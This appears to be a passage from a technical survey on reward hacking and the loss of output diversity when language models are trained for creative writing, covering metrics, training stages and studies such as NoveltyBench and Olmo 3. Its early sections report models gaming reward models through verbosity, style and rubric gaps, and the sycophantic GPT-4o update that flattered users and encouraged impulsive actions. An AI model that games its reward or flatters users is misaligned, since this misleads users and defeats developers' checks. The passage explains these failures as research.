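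Even when length control works, it removes only one way to get a high score. In the 2024 study of direct preference methods, a length correction did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes such cases as redirected optimisation pressure, meaning that when one bias is corrected, the model learns to exploit another.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

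OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To illustrate, suppose a candid reply to a poor short story scores 2 on the primary signal and 0 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 1 and 3. If user feedback counts for a fifth as much as the primary signal, the candid reply wins by 2.0 to 1.6. If it counts for half as much, the same scores make the flattering reply win by 2.5 to 2.0.

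OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of user feedback from those of the other changes.

The tests before release did not stop the update. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. That trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as the new reward, so a fault that earned thumbs-ups could look like an improvement in both. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next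 day. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The episode shows a limit of one standard remedy, which is to collect fresh labels on the model's latest output and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing a run into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would add β · d · ln k to the final gold score. The estimate, which they had not tested, assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage. New labels can expose text that an old reward model overrates only if the labellers mark it down, and users who enjoy flattery will keep rewarding it.

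### Ornament, formatting and rubrics

In fiction, the exploited feature is often a mannerism, such as the stock openings of Wu and colleagues' long-form model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) groups stylistic shortcuts with verbosity as surface features that are easier for a reward model to represent than quality itself. Formatting can also become a shortcut. If labellers who skim prefer answers with headings and bullet points, training may add them to answers that would read better as plain paragraphs.

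A rubric can lower the risk by listing what counts as good writing, but it leaves out whatever its writer did not think of. A story could meet separate criteria for vivid imagery, varied sentences and a surprising ending and still be tiresome to read.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ways in which such training goes wrong. The judge that supplies the reward may credit criteria that better judges find unmet, or the rubric may be incomplete. The study evaluated the trained model with three leading language models from different families. A stronger training judge greatly reduced the first problem but did not eliminate it, and it did not solve the second. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges assessing overall quality without the rubric preferred the model from before reinforcement learning. The study covered open-ended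 tasks in general and used only models as judges, so human readers of fiction might disagree with both sets of verdicts.

Developers can watch for this divergence during training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the model's responses every 20 steps. The warning sign is a change in the gap between their scores as training proceeds. The size of the gap means little, since one judge may be more lenient. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives a judge known biases to study how the model learns to exploit them.

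*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trains a model for creative writing using LitBench's reward model and evaluates it at intervals on a separate creative-writing benchmark. It treats a rising reward with a falling benchmark score as a sign of reward hacking. The method uses a large language model to look for exploitative patterns in the training output and adds penalties for them as they appear. In a parallel experiment on counselling, it produced 20 penalties and later retired some of them. The method depends on the large model recognising a fault, which is easier with a repeated phrase than with a dull plot.

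An outside benchmark can also miss a complete failure, as WritingBench did with the gibberish in Jia and colleagues' study.

### Rewards from the model's own probabilities

Some developers try to avoid judges by using an endogenous reward, which comes from the language model's own probabilities. This kind of reward had worked for mathematics, where a confident answer is more likely to be right. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested it on writing. They fine-tuned a model on good examples, froze a copy and rewarded each new token by the logarithm of the probability the copy gave it.

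In prose, this reward favours the most predictable word. For "The house had stood empty for", the invented model from the first section gives "years" 60%, "weeks" 30% and "generations" 10%. The rewards are the natural logs of these probabilities: −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. Drawing words at those rates gives an average reward of −0.90, while always writing "years" gives −0.51, so without a penalty the best policy is to write "years" every time.

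A KL penalty softens this result. If the frozen copy is also the reference model, the optimum for a single word is proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp( ln π_ref(y) / β ) = π_ref(y)^(1 + 1/β)

where β is once more the weight on the penalty. At β = 1 this squares the probabilities, giving "years" 78%, "weeks" 20% and "generations" 2%, exactly as if the developer had set the temperature to 0.5. At β = 0.1, "years" takes more than 99.9%. Wang and colleagues set β to 0.001, although they also average the reward over each text and standardise it within groups, so the formula doesn't describe their runs exactly.

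They call the resulting drift towards formulaic text "triviality bias". During training, the model's next-token probabilities became steadily more concentrated on a few choices. Yet training a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with the endogenous reward raised eight of its nine benchmark scores. The ninth, on a test that includes continuing long narratives, fell from 85.8 to 84.7.

The proposed correction gives extra reward to words that became more likely during fine-tuning:

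reward = ln π_s + k · (1 − π_s)^λ · ln( π_s / π_b )

Here π_s and π_b are a token's probabilities after and before fine-tuning, and the team used k = 3 and λ = 2. Suppose fine-tuning raised "generations" from 2% to 10% and lowered "years" from 70% to 60%. The reward is now +1.6 for "generations" and −0.6 for "years".

With this correction, the model beat the fine-tuned one on all nine scores, and its score for literature and the arts rose from 63.1 to 67.8, compared with 64.6 for the uncorrected reward. But the correction doesn't remove the incentive to settle on one choice. Both sets of probabilities are frozen, so each word still has a fixed reward in a given context. Without a penalty, the best policy would now be to write "generations" every time. In the experiments, the corrected reward slowed the loss of variety in word choice but didn't stop it.

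Rewarding predictable words also did some good. When the team removed the ln π_s term and kept only the correction, all nine scores fell below those of the fine-tuned model. This is probably because many improbable words are mistakes, so favouring probable ones keeps a text coherent. But the judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, may simply have given familiar prose higher scores. The main results also lack a comparison with the fine-tuned model sampled at a lower temperature, which could show whether the endogenous reward taught the model anything beyond choosing more probable words.

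## How the diversity of a model's outputs is measured

A diversity score measures how much the texts in a set differ from one another. Its meaning depends on how researchers assembled the set and what they counted as a difference. Researchers who make these choices differently can reach opposite conclusions about whether training made the same model's outputs more or less varied.

### Which texts to compare

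Researchers can measure diversity among several responses to one prompt, responses to different prompts, or responses from different models. Suppose two models each write ten stories for each of ten prompts. Model A uses one plot for all ten stories on a prompt, but a new plot for each prompt. Model B writes ten different plots for every prompt, but uses the same ten each time. Both sets of 100 stories contain ten plots with ten stories each, so a diversity score for the pooled stories would be the same, even though Model B would be much more useful to someone who wanted alternatives for one prompt.

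Different models can also produce similar outputs, even when each model's own outputs are varied. If a hundred models all drew on Model B's ten plots, readers who switched models would still get the same ten plots.

In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) asked two small models for five-sentence stories, drawing ten for each of 1,000 prompts. Each prompt required a different set of three words, but the stories' openings still tended to repeat the same grammatical patterns across prompts.

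How a model's diversity compares with that of humans also depends on whether the baseline is one person or a group. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) point out in *NoveltyBench* that one person asked repeatedly for the best car will probably keep naming the same one, while a group will name many. A model that repeats itself may therefore be less varied than a group but no less varied than an individual.

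### Counting words and phrases

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of n words or tokens. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams in a set of texts by the total number. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so its distinct-1 score is 0.8.

Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, show that this score falls as texts get longer, because a longer text has more chances to repeat a word. Their expectation-adjusted version is

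EAD = N / ( V · [ 1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C ] )

where N is the number of different words, C is the total number and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the number of different words one would expect if all words were equally likely. Suppose a program picks words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000. A sample of 100 words contains about 95 different ones, for a distinct-1 score of 0.95, and a sample of 1,000 contains about 632, for a score of 0.63. The adjusted score is about 1 in both cases.

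Liu and colleagues tested both scores against crowd workers' ratings of ten dialogue systems. The adjustment raised the rank correlation from 0.42 to 0.62 on everyday conversations and from 0.62 to 0.65 on film subtitles. The adjusted score still fell for longer Twitter posts, so the adjustment didn't remove the effect of length everywhere.

Neither score can detect when two stories have the same plot in different words. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared related models on 100 story prompts and reports the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. Measured by wording alone, models trained with reinforcement learning were more diverse than SFT models (d = 3.60), but their stories were far less varied in concept and theme, according to a language model judge (d = −4.67).

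### Comparing meanings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually measure diversity by averaging the distance between the embeddings of every pair of texts. Rewording a text without changing its meaning therefore adds little to the score, but the result depends on what the embedding model learned to treat as similar. The model may give two ghost stories similar embeddings because they share a subject, even if their plots have little in common.

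The average distance also becomes less sensitive as variety increases. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) illustrates this with sets of items whose kinds are completely dissimilar. If m kinds are equally common, two random draws differ with probability 1 − 1/m, which is also the average distance. Going from two kinds to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from ten to twenty raises it only from 0.90 to 0.95.

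Their alternative, the Vendi score, estimates the effective number of different items in a set. It starts with a table K that records the similarity of every pair of texts, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the table by the number of texts, n, gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ are never negative and add up to 1. The score is

Vendi = exp( −Σ λᵢ · ln λᵢ )

Take three stories, of which two are identical and the third is unrelated to them:

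| | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Story 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Story 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In a simple case like this, each non-zero eigenvalue is the share of the set that belongs to one group of identical stories. The eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the sum in the formula is 0.637 and the score is e^0.637, or about 1.89 effective stories. The score would be 1 if all three stories were identical and 3 if they were unrelated.

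The Vendi score and the average distance can rank two sets in opposite orders. If every pair among three stories has a similarity of 0.5, the average distance is 0.5, lower than the 0.67 for the set with the duplicate. But the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which give a higher Vendi score, 2.38.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family of scores that give different weight to rare items. The set with the duplicate scores 2 if every kind counts equally, however rare, and 1.5 if only the most common kind counts. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes that most measures based on how a whole set is distributed can similarly be interpreted as effective numbers.

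Effective numbers are comparable only when they are computed with the same similarity function. If an embedding model gives unrelated stories a similarity of 0.8 because they are all English fiction, ten of them would have a Vendi score of about 2.4. Friedman and Dieng recommend using the score alongside a measure of quality, since it doesn't measure how good the texts are.

Natural language inference (NLI) models can also be used to compare meaning. An NLI model classifies whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and the share of contradictory pairs can serve as a diversity figure. This works well for short answers to a question, since "the ghost was real" and "the ghost was a trick" contradict each other despite their similar wording. It works poorly for whole stories, which can differ without contradicting each other. For example, a story about a haunted lighthouse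 doesn't contradict one about a wedding, so the pair would add nothing to the figure.

### Counting useful alternatives

Zhang and colleagues count two responses as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names therefore count as the same. They labelled 1,100 pairs of responses by this rule and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them to classify pairs the same way. To score a set of responses, the classifier compares each new response with one from every existing group. The new response joins the first group that matches, or starts its own if none does. Distinct-k is the number of groups after k responses.

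NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts, including requests for stories, opinions and dice rolls. Zhang and colleagues drew ten responses to each at a temperature of 1 and also calculated a second score, utility, that takes quality into account:

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) · Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · newᵢ · uᵢ

Here p is the probability that a user asks for another response, which the team set to 0.8. The quality uᵢ of response i runs from 1 to 10 and comes from a reward model, while newᵢ is 1 if the response starts a new group and 0 if it belongs to an earlier one. A model that gave the same perfect response ten times would score 2.24.

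| Model | Different responses out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied responses of the 20 models, but GPT-4o had higher utility because its responses were better. All 20 models are now old, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current systems.

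The classifier's errors distort the counts. Its reported accuracy on 100 test pairs is 79% in the main text and 71% in the appendix. If it misjudged every kind of pair 20% of the time, independently, ten responses that were all different would form only about 5.5 groups on average, because each new response has several chances of a false match. Ten equivalent responses would form about 2. Some models scored outside this range, so the classifier must be wrong less than 20% of the time on the easiest pairs, but its errors could still make large differences in variety look smaller than they are.

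Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers were more varied than those of most models. Three leading models roughly matched that variety when the researchers kept the models' earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time. This method measures how many alternatives a model can produce with its earlier answers in context, whereas independent sampling measures what it does by default.

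### Plot, emotion and character

General measures don't explain how stories are alike. For that, researchers choose particular features of a story and measure how they vary.

Some features can be measured just by counting, such as the names, settings and professions that recur in model-written fiction. But the number of different values can overstate diversity. If half the heroes in 100 stories share one name and the other 50 each have a unique name, the set contains 51 names, but its Vendi score is only about 14 when similarity is 1 for the same name and 0 otherwise.

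#### StoryScope

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) measured 304 features of storytelling, including plot, character, time and style. A language model inferred a writing prompt from each of 10,272 human-written short stories from published books. Five models from different companies then wrote from the same prompts, producing 51,336 stories. Stories in the whole collection averaged about 4,750 words.

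GPT-5.1 compared a small set of these stories and proposed features that distinguished their sources. Gemini 3 Flash then read every story and recorded its features, such as how often the story jumps in time or whether the protagonist's choices decide the ending. Its answers agreed well with human answers on a sample of 240.

The narrator explained the theme in 77% of the model stories and 52% of the human ones. The models also wrote more stories without a subplot (79% compared with 57%) and used fewer flashbacks and other departures from chronological order. These are differences in what is typical of each group, and they could exist even if both groups were equally varied.

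The team measured variety by treating each story's features as a position in space. Human stories lay 33.2 units from the human average, while a typical model's stories lay 27.4 units from that model's average. This compares many human authors with one model at a time, but combining the models might not close the gap, because their average positions were only 4.3 units apart, compared with 6.6 units between the human average and a model's. A classifier that used only narrative features also confused models with one another much more often than it confused them with people.

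Russell and colleagues call a story rare if it is far from its 25 nearest neighbours. By this measure, 24.7% of human stories were among the rarest tenth, compared with 7.1% of model stories. Some of that difference may arise because the collection had five model stories for every human one, which gave model stories more potential neighbours. The features also came from a search for differences between sources, so a more neutral set might place human and model stories closer together.

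The narrative features capture something other than wording. After a model rewrote clichés and ornate passages in 278 Gemini stories, the classifier's score for distinguishing the stories from human ones fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

#### Flatness within a story

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide the complaint that model fiction feels flat into three dimensions: emotion, style and movement between topics. They truncated short stories at four points, had versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue them, and compared the continuations with the original endings. The table gives the results for about 3,000 stories from *The New Yorker*.

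| Measure | Human | Base model | Final tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variance of style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

To track topic movement, the researchers computed an embedding for each sentence and measured the jump from each embedding to the next. They calculated unevenness as the standard deviation of a story's jumps divided by their average. The tuned model's jumps were more even than those in the human stories, and slightly larger on average.

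This measures variety within a story rather than between stories, so a model that wrote the same highly uneven story a hundred times would score well. The emotion figures don't reflect order, so a story in which conflict builds could have the same percentages as one in which it fades.

The style figure compares stories with one another, but it also compares one model with many human authors. Li and colleagues therefore also compared five continuations of the same opening. The variance among continuations from the last two training stages was about 40% of the base model's, so the loss of diversity doesn't depend on the comparison with humans.

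Some of the base model's high style variance may come from malformed prose. Its *New Yorker* continuations averaged about 500 words in 12 sentences, or 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 in the human text.

The team repeated the test with stories from a public website and from a writing workshop. On a scale where 0 means two sets of texts have the same style, the human sources differed by up to 0.61, while the tuned model's continuations of them differed by at most 0.01. The tuned model therefore wrote in nearly the same style whatever kind of story it continued.

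The emotion classifier matched the reference labels on only 66% of test sentences, and no readers judged whether the continuations felt flat. In three other model families, the tuned models' outputs also had less conflict and surprise than the base models' and moved between topics more evenly, though the results for style were less consistent.

### What can distort a comparison

Sampling settings can change the measured diversity of the same model. The invented model from the first section continues "The house had stood empty for" in three ways. Its effective number of continuations is 1.8 at a temperature of 0.5, 2.5 at 1, and 2.8 at 2. Zhang and colleagues describe their temperature of 1 as a best case for diversity, because most companies' default settings produce less.

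The share of distinct outputs also depends on the number of samples. If a model chooses evenly among five plots, ten stories contain 4.5 different plots on average, so the share of distinct plots is 45%. With 50 stories, the share falls to 10%. Shypula and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared groups of different sizes, so they switched to the share of pairs that differ. In this example, that share would average 80% for any number of stories.

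Length affects many measures besides distinct-n. Deshpande and colleagues measured diversity by entropy, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a model, and found that it fell as stories got longer. When they imitated an earlier method that selects varied responses without controlling for length, the chosen responses averaged 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. Limiting the difference within each pair to five words reduced the average gap to about one word. Without such a limit, training meant to increase diversity could teach a model to write shorter responses. The team also proposes a metric, Diversity Decile, that adjusts for length.

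Incoherent text can score highest. Random words rarely repeat a phrase and have no shared plot, so they look diverse by most of these measures. A base model's score also rises when its text goes off topic, though by less.

### Variety among acceptable outputs

Shypula and colleagues argue that variety is useful only among outputs that are good enough to use. For stories, they define the effective difference between texts a and b as

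d(a, b) = V(a) · V(b) · (1 − similarity)

where V is a quality score from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 mini judged both quality and similarity. Suppose that a base model's stories have a quality of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.2, while a tuned model's have 0.8 and 0.6. The base model's stories are twice as different from one another, at 0.8 to 0.4. After weighting for quality, the tuned model leads by 0.256 to 0.072.

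The same reversal occurred in the experiment. Before weighting by quality, stories by models trained with reinforcement learning were much less varied than those by SFT models (d = −4.67), but after weighting they were more varied (d = 2.76). The higher weighted score doesn't mean that the models had a wider range of good ideas, because the formula multiplies two quality scores. Doubling the quality of every story quadruples the result even if the stories stay equally similar. The judge's scores may also favor the same qualities that preference training rewards.

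The team's experiment with programs separates the two effects more clearly, because a computer can check whether a program runs and whether two programs give the same outputs. Each model wrote 32 programs for each of 108 loosely specified tasks. Among programs that ran without errors, preference-tuned models generally produced more duplicates than SFT models. But so many more of their programs ran that they still scored higher overall.

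That overall score is also flawed, because it can rise when more programs fail. The published definition counts a pair as different when one program works and the other fails. If all the working programs did the same thing, a model would score 0 when every program worked and just over 0.5 when half of them failed.

The right comparison depends on how easily a user can discard bad outputs. Suppose that 20% of a base model's stories are acceptable and all of those are different, while 90% of a tuned model's are acceptable but half of those repeat another story. From 32 draws, the base model gives about 6 different acceptable stories and the tuned model about 14. If the user can sort through 160 draws, the base model gives 32. The tuned model may not gain as much from the extra draws, because a model with a narrow range of stories soon starts repeating them.

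### What a diversity figure should state

A reported figure is hard to interpret unless the researchers state at least:

- whether they compared responses to one prompt, across prompts or across models, with the number of prompts and of responses to each
- the exact instructions, the temperature and any limit on which tokens the model could draw
- the measure, including the embedding model, classifier or judge behind it, and how well it agrees with people
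- the average length of the texts and any adjustment for it
- the share of outputs that were acceptable, with the diversity figure before and after removing the rest
- for a human baseline, whether the texts came from one writer or many

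## How much diversity is lost, and at which stage of training

A tuned model has usually gone through several kinds of training, so comparing it only with its base model can't show which kind narrowed its output. Researchers also need to compare copies saved between stages. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*.

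### Summaries before and after reinforcement learning

The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Reddit posts with summaries (the SFT model), trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons, and then trained the SFT model using PPO with a KL penalty. The final model differs from the SFT model only by the PPO step, so comparing the two isolates the effect of reinforcement learning from a learned reward. The team also tested best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model.

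The team measured variety by sampling 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. The RLHF model's summaries of any one post were much less varied than the SFT model's, both in wording and in the distance between their embeddings. A measure based on contradictions between summaries showed no meaningful difference. When the team compared summaries of different posts, using one per post, the RLHF model's were still less varied, but by a much smaller margin. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the less varied RLHF summaries to the SFT ones.

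Across posts, the best-of-16 summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the SFT model's, although the same reward model chose them. Kirk and colleagues conclude that using a reward model can't fully explain the loss of diversity across posts. But best-of-16 moves at most 1.84 nats from the SFT model, and PPO may have moved further, so the two methods may not have applied the same optimization pressure. The loss was largest among summaries of a single post, but the published comparison of those summaries covers only the SFT and RLHF models.

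One result conflicts with the theory of penalised training. The team tried KL weights from 0.01 to 1, and the higher weights produced less varied and generally worse summaries of each post. According to the formula for the optimum, a large enough weight should return the model to the SFT model's probabilities and so to its variety. The runs with high weights probably ended some way from their optimum.

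Kirk and colleagues' evidence is also narrower than their paper's title suggests. In early tests on general instructions, using models released by another team, they saw no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspect their measures, designed for short texts, worked poorly on longer responses. They suggest SFT may suit story generation better than RLHF, but they didn't test either method on stories.

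### Olmo 3, stage by stage

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* follows 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through 15 tasks, from mathematics to story prompts. The researchers drew 16 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and removed any written reasoning before measuring variety. The models belong to three lines that start from one base model:

- **Think** went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
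- **Instruct** started from the Think line's SFT model. It had a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without the reasoning, and then its own DPO and reinforcement learning.
- **RL-Zero** consists of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, measured by embedding distance and averaged over the tasks.

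| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Later stages have less diversity left to remove. DPO removed 37% of the diversity remaining in the Instruct model and 11% of that remaining in the Think model, so the two lines differ less than the figures 23 and 4 suggest, but they still differ.

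The Instruct line's 38% loss is the net result of two rounds of SFT. The first cut diversity to 38% of the base model's, and the second raised it to 62%, so SFT can increase diversity as well as reduce it. The researchers attribute the recovery mainly to the second dataset's wider range of sources, but that dataset also differs in other ways, and retraining a narrow model on anything new might restore some variety. They conclude that the make-up of the data determines when and how sharply diversity falls. Because the Instruct line started from the Think line's SFT model, comparing the two lines can't fully separate the effect of the data from that of the earlier training.

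The loss of diversity at the SFT stage may also come from the models whose responses are used as training data. DeepSeek R1, for example, had already gone through reinforcement learning, so a model that imitates its responses can pick up any narrowness that reinforcement learning produced, and the loss is then counted under SFT.

### What happened to the stories

The averages hide a different pattern in fiction. These are the embedding distances between stories for the same prompt, where a higher number means more variety:

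| Model | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| After SFT | 0.240 | 0.276 |
| After DPO | 0.205 | 0.225 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.199 | 0.202 |

On stories, SFT accounted for 88% of the total loss of diversity in the Think line and 78% in the Instruct line. DPO then removed 15% and 18% of the remaining diversity, respectively. DPO had a much larger effect on some other tasks. On one set of news summaries, it reduced the Instruct model's distance from 0.282 to 0.083. Reinforcement learning slightly increased the Think line's diversity on average, but not on stories.

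The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different stories in a set, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 for sets of 16 stories. Sixteen stories with different plots would also score about 2.7 if every pair had a similarity of 0.8, so the drop doesn't mean the tuned models produced only two or three plots.

The Think line's stories grew closer in meaning, but their wording became more varied, and their score for varied phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The base model's low score may partly reflect repetition, which is common when a base model writes at a low temperature.

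GPT-4.1 mini preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The base model is easy to beat because it often doesn't treat a prompt as a request, so some of the lost variety may have been stories that nobody would want. On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers separated useful variety from unwanted variety by measuring diversity among correct responses only. By this measure, 83% of the fall in diversity remained on a test of following precise instructions, but less than 10% remained on one programming test. Stories have no equivalent check, so the useful share of their lost variety is unknown.

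The researchers also made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning first. This did not restore the variety on most tasks, but for stories the distance rose from 0.199 to 0.245, closing about 13% of the gap to the base model. They suggest that the written reasoning leads the model to follow a narrative template.

The RL-Zero models kept essentially all of the base model's variety in fiction, with distances between 0.52 and 0.55. But they won only about half of their comparisons with the base model, so training had hardly changed the quality of their stories. The researchers note that the rewards included no signal for creative writing. In all three lines, reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. A developer therefore can't use the 93% to predict how much variety would survive training against a reward model that scores prose.

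### Isolating a learned reward

Kirk and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of a learned reward, but the text it studies consists of short summaries. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, from 2024, also follows a series of models through controlled fine-tuning. It distinguishes the spread of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished outputs, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently. The two can differ because a model can spread probability across many possible words at almost every step and still tell the same story each time.

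The Olmo 3 paper cites that study as finding that the loss of diversity on creative tasks occurs at the reward step, and cites other research from 2025 that found the steepest drop in diversity for narrative generation at DPO. Shypula and colleagues' results for concept and theme in stories are similar. These results differ from the pattern in Olmo 3, where SFT, the first stage, removed most of the diversity. A plausible reason is that more varied SFT data leaves more diversity for a later preference stage to remove.

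### The same answers from different models

Variety can also disappear between models, so that switching to another company's model brings nothing new. *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study led by Liwei Jiang at the University of Washington, measures sameness both within a single model and between models. According to the university's Allen School (2026), the study's dataset contains 26,000 open-ended queries from real use, with more than 31,000 human preference annotations.

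According to a reader's notes on the paper *2025 Artificial Hivemind The Open Ended Homogeneity of Language Models (and Beyond)* (2026), the team used 100 of these queries for the main experiment. The team studied more than 70 models and presented 25 in detail. Each model answered each query 50 times at a temperature of 1, with nucleus sampling at 90%, and the team compared the answers by their embeddings.

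The newsletter *AI keeps getting smarter but it's starting to think alike* reports that the embeddings of one model's answers to the same query had a similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The share fell to 61% when researchers raised the temperature to 2 and excluded only tokens less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one, a method meant to allow more variety. Much of the similarity therefore remains after a large change in the sampling settings. The absolute figures are harder to judge, because answers to one query share a subject and would have fairly similar embeddings even if different people had written them.

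In the best-known example of different models writing alike, researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. ClawSouls' company blog post *Write a metaphor about time* reports that the 1,250 responses came down to two ideas, time as a river and time as a weaver. A short metaphor leaves less room for variety than a story, and a single example can't represent 100 queries.

Agreement between finished models also doesn't show which stage of training caused it. Companies pretrain on overlapping text, fine-tune on one another's output and collect preferences from people with similar tastes, and any of these could make their models agree. Human writing often compares time to a river, so pretraining alone might lead many models to that metaphor. A stock phrase that people rarely use would be stronger evidence that a later stage was responsible.

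### Elias and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories by giving four models five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that reasons before it answers. At least one of 11 words, all of them names, jobs or places, appeared in 88.3% of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51% and a character called Elias in 26%.

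Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the source. Olmo 3's training data are public, so they could count the same words at each stage. They used 2,700 contemporary novels for comparison. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Generated stories | Novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Stories in later training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
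| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |

Word frequency in pretraining text can't explain these rates on its own. The names are much more common in the stories used for later training than in pretraining text, but the models still write "Elias" 46 times as often as it appears in those stories, and "lighthouse" about 300 times as often.

Of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's later training data, 3,053 (3.9%) contain at least one of the 11 words. The share is 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% among the preferred responses in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. (The counts for the three stages add up to 3,010, slightly below the stated total.) The SFT data contain over two thirds of these stories, so the rising share doesn't by itself show that the later stages taught the model its habit. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on responses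 it writes during the run, so counting stories in a dataset doesn't measure what that stage reinforced.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, call this an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno make the weaker claim that the frequency of the words in the training data does not explain their dominance, and they leave the cause to future work. They did not retrain the model without the 3,053 stories to test whether the habit depends on them.

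The 3.9% may also be the wrong baseline. About three quarters of the stories come from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, or from datasets derived from it, and fan fiction is one of the main topics. People who ask for fan fiction usually name the characters, so the model has no need for a name like Elias. When the request is only "Write a story", the model has to invent a name and a setting. A better baseline would be the share of stories with lighthouses among responses to requests with equally little detail, which could be much higher than 3.9%.

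If 3.9% is the right baseline, training multiplied the odds of these words by about 190. Under the formula for penalised training, a reward advantage of 0.52 would be enough to produce that increase at β = 0.1. A small group of examples can therefore dominate a model's stories if later training favours them even moderately.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured how concentrated names are across a wider set of 20 models and four languages. When nothing was done to vary the names, two randomly chosen characters had the same name 7.3% of the time on average, about the rate expected from a pool of 14 equally common names. They also found that the most common names differ between models and languages, so the names used by different companies' models overlap only partly.

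### Models that vary more than people

Not every tuned model is less varied than the people it imitates. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with human responses using a collision ratio:

R = (chance that two model responses match) / (chance that two human responses match)

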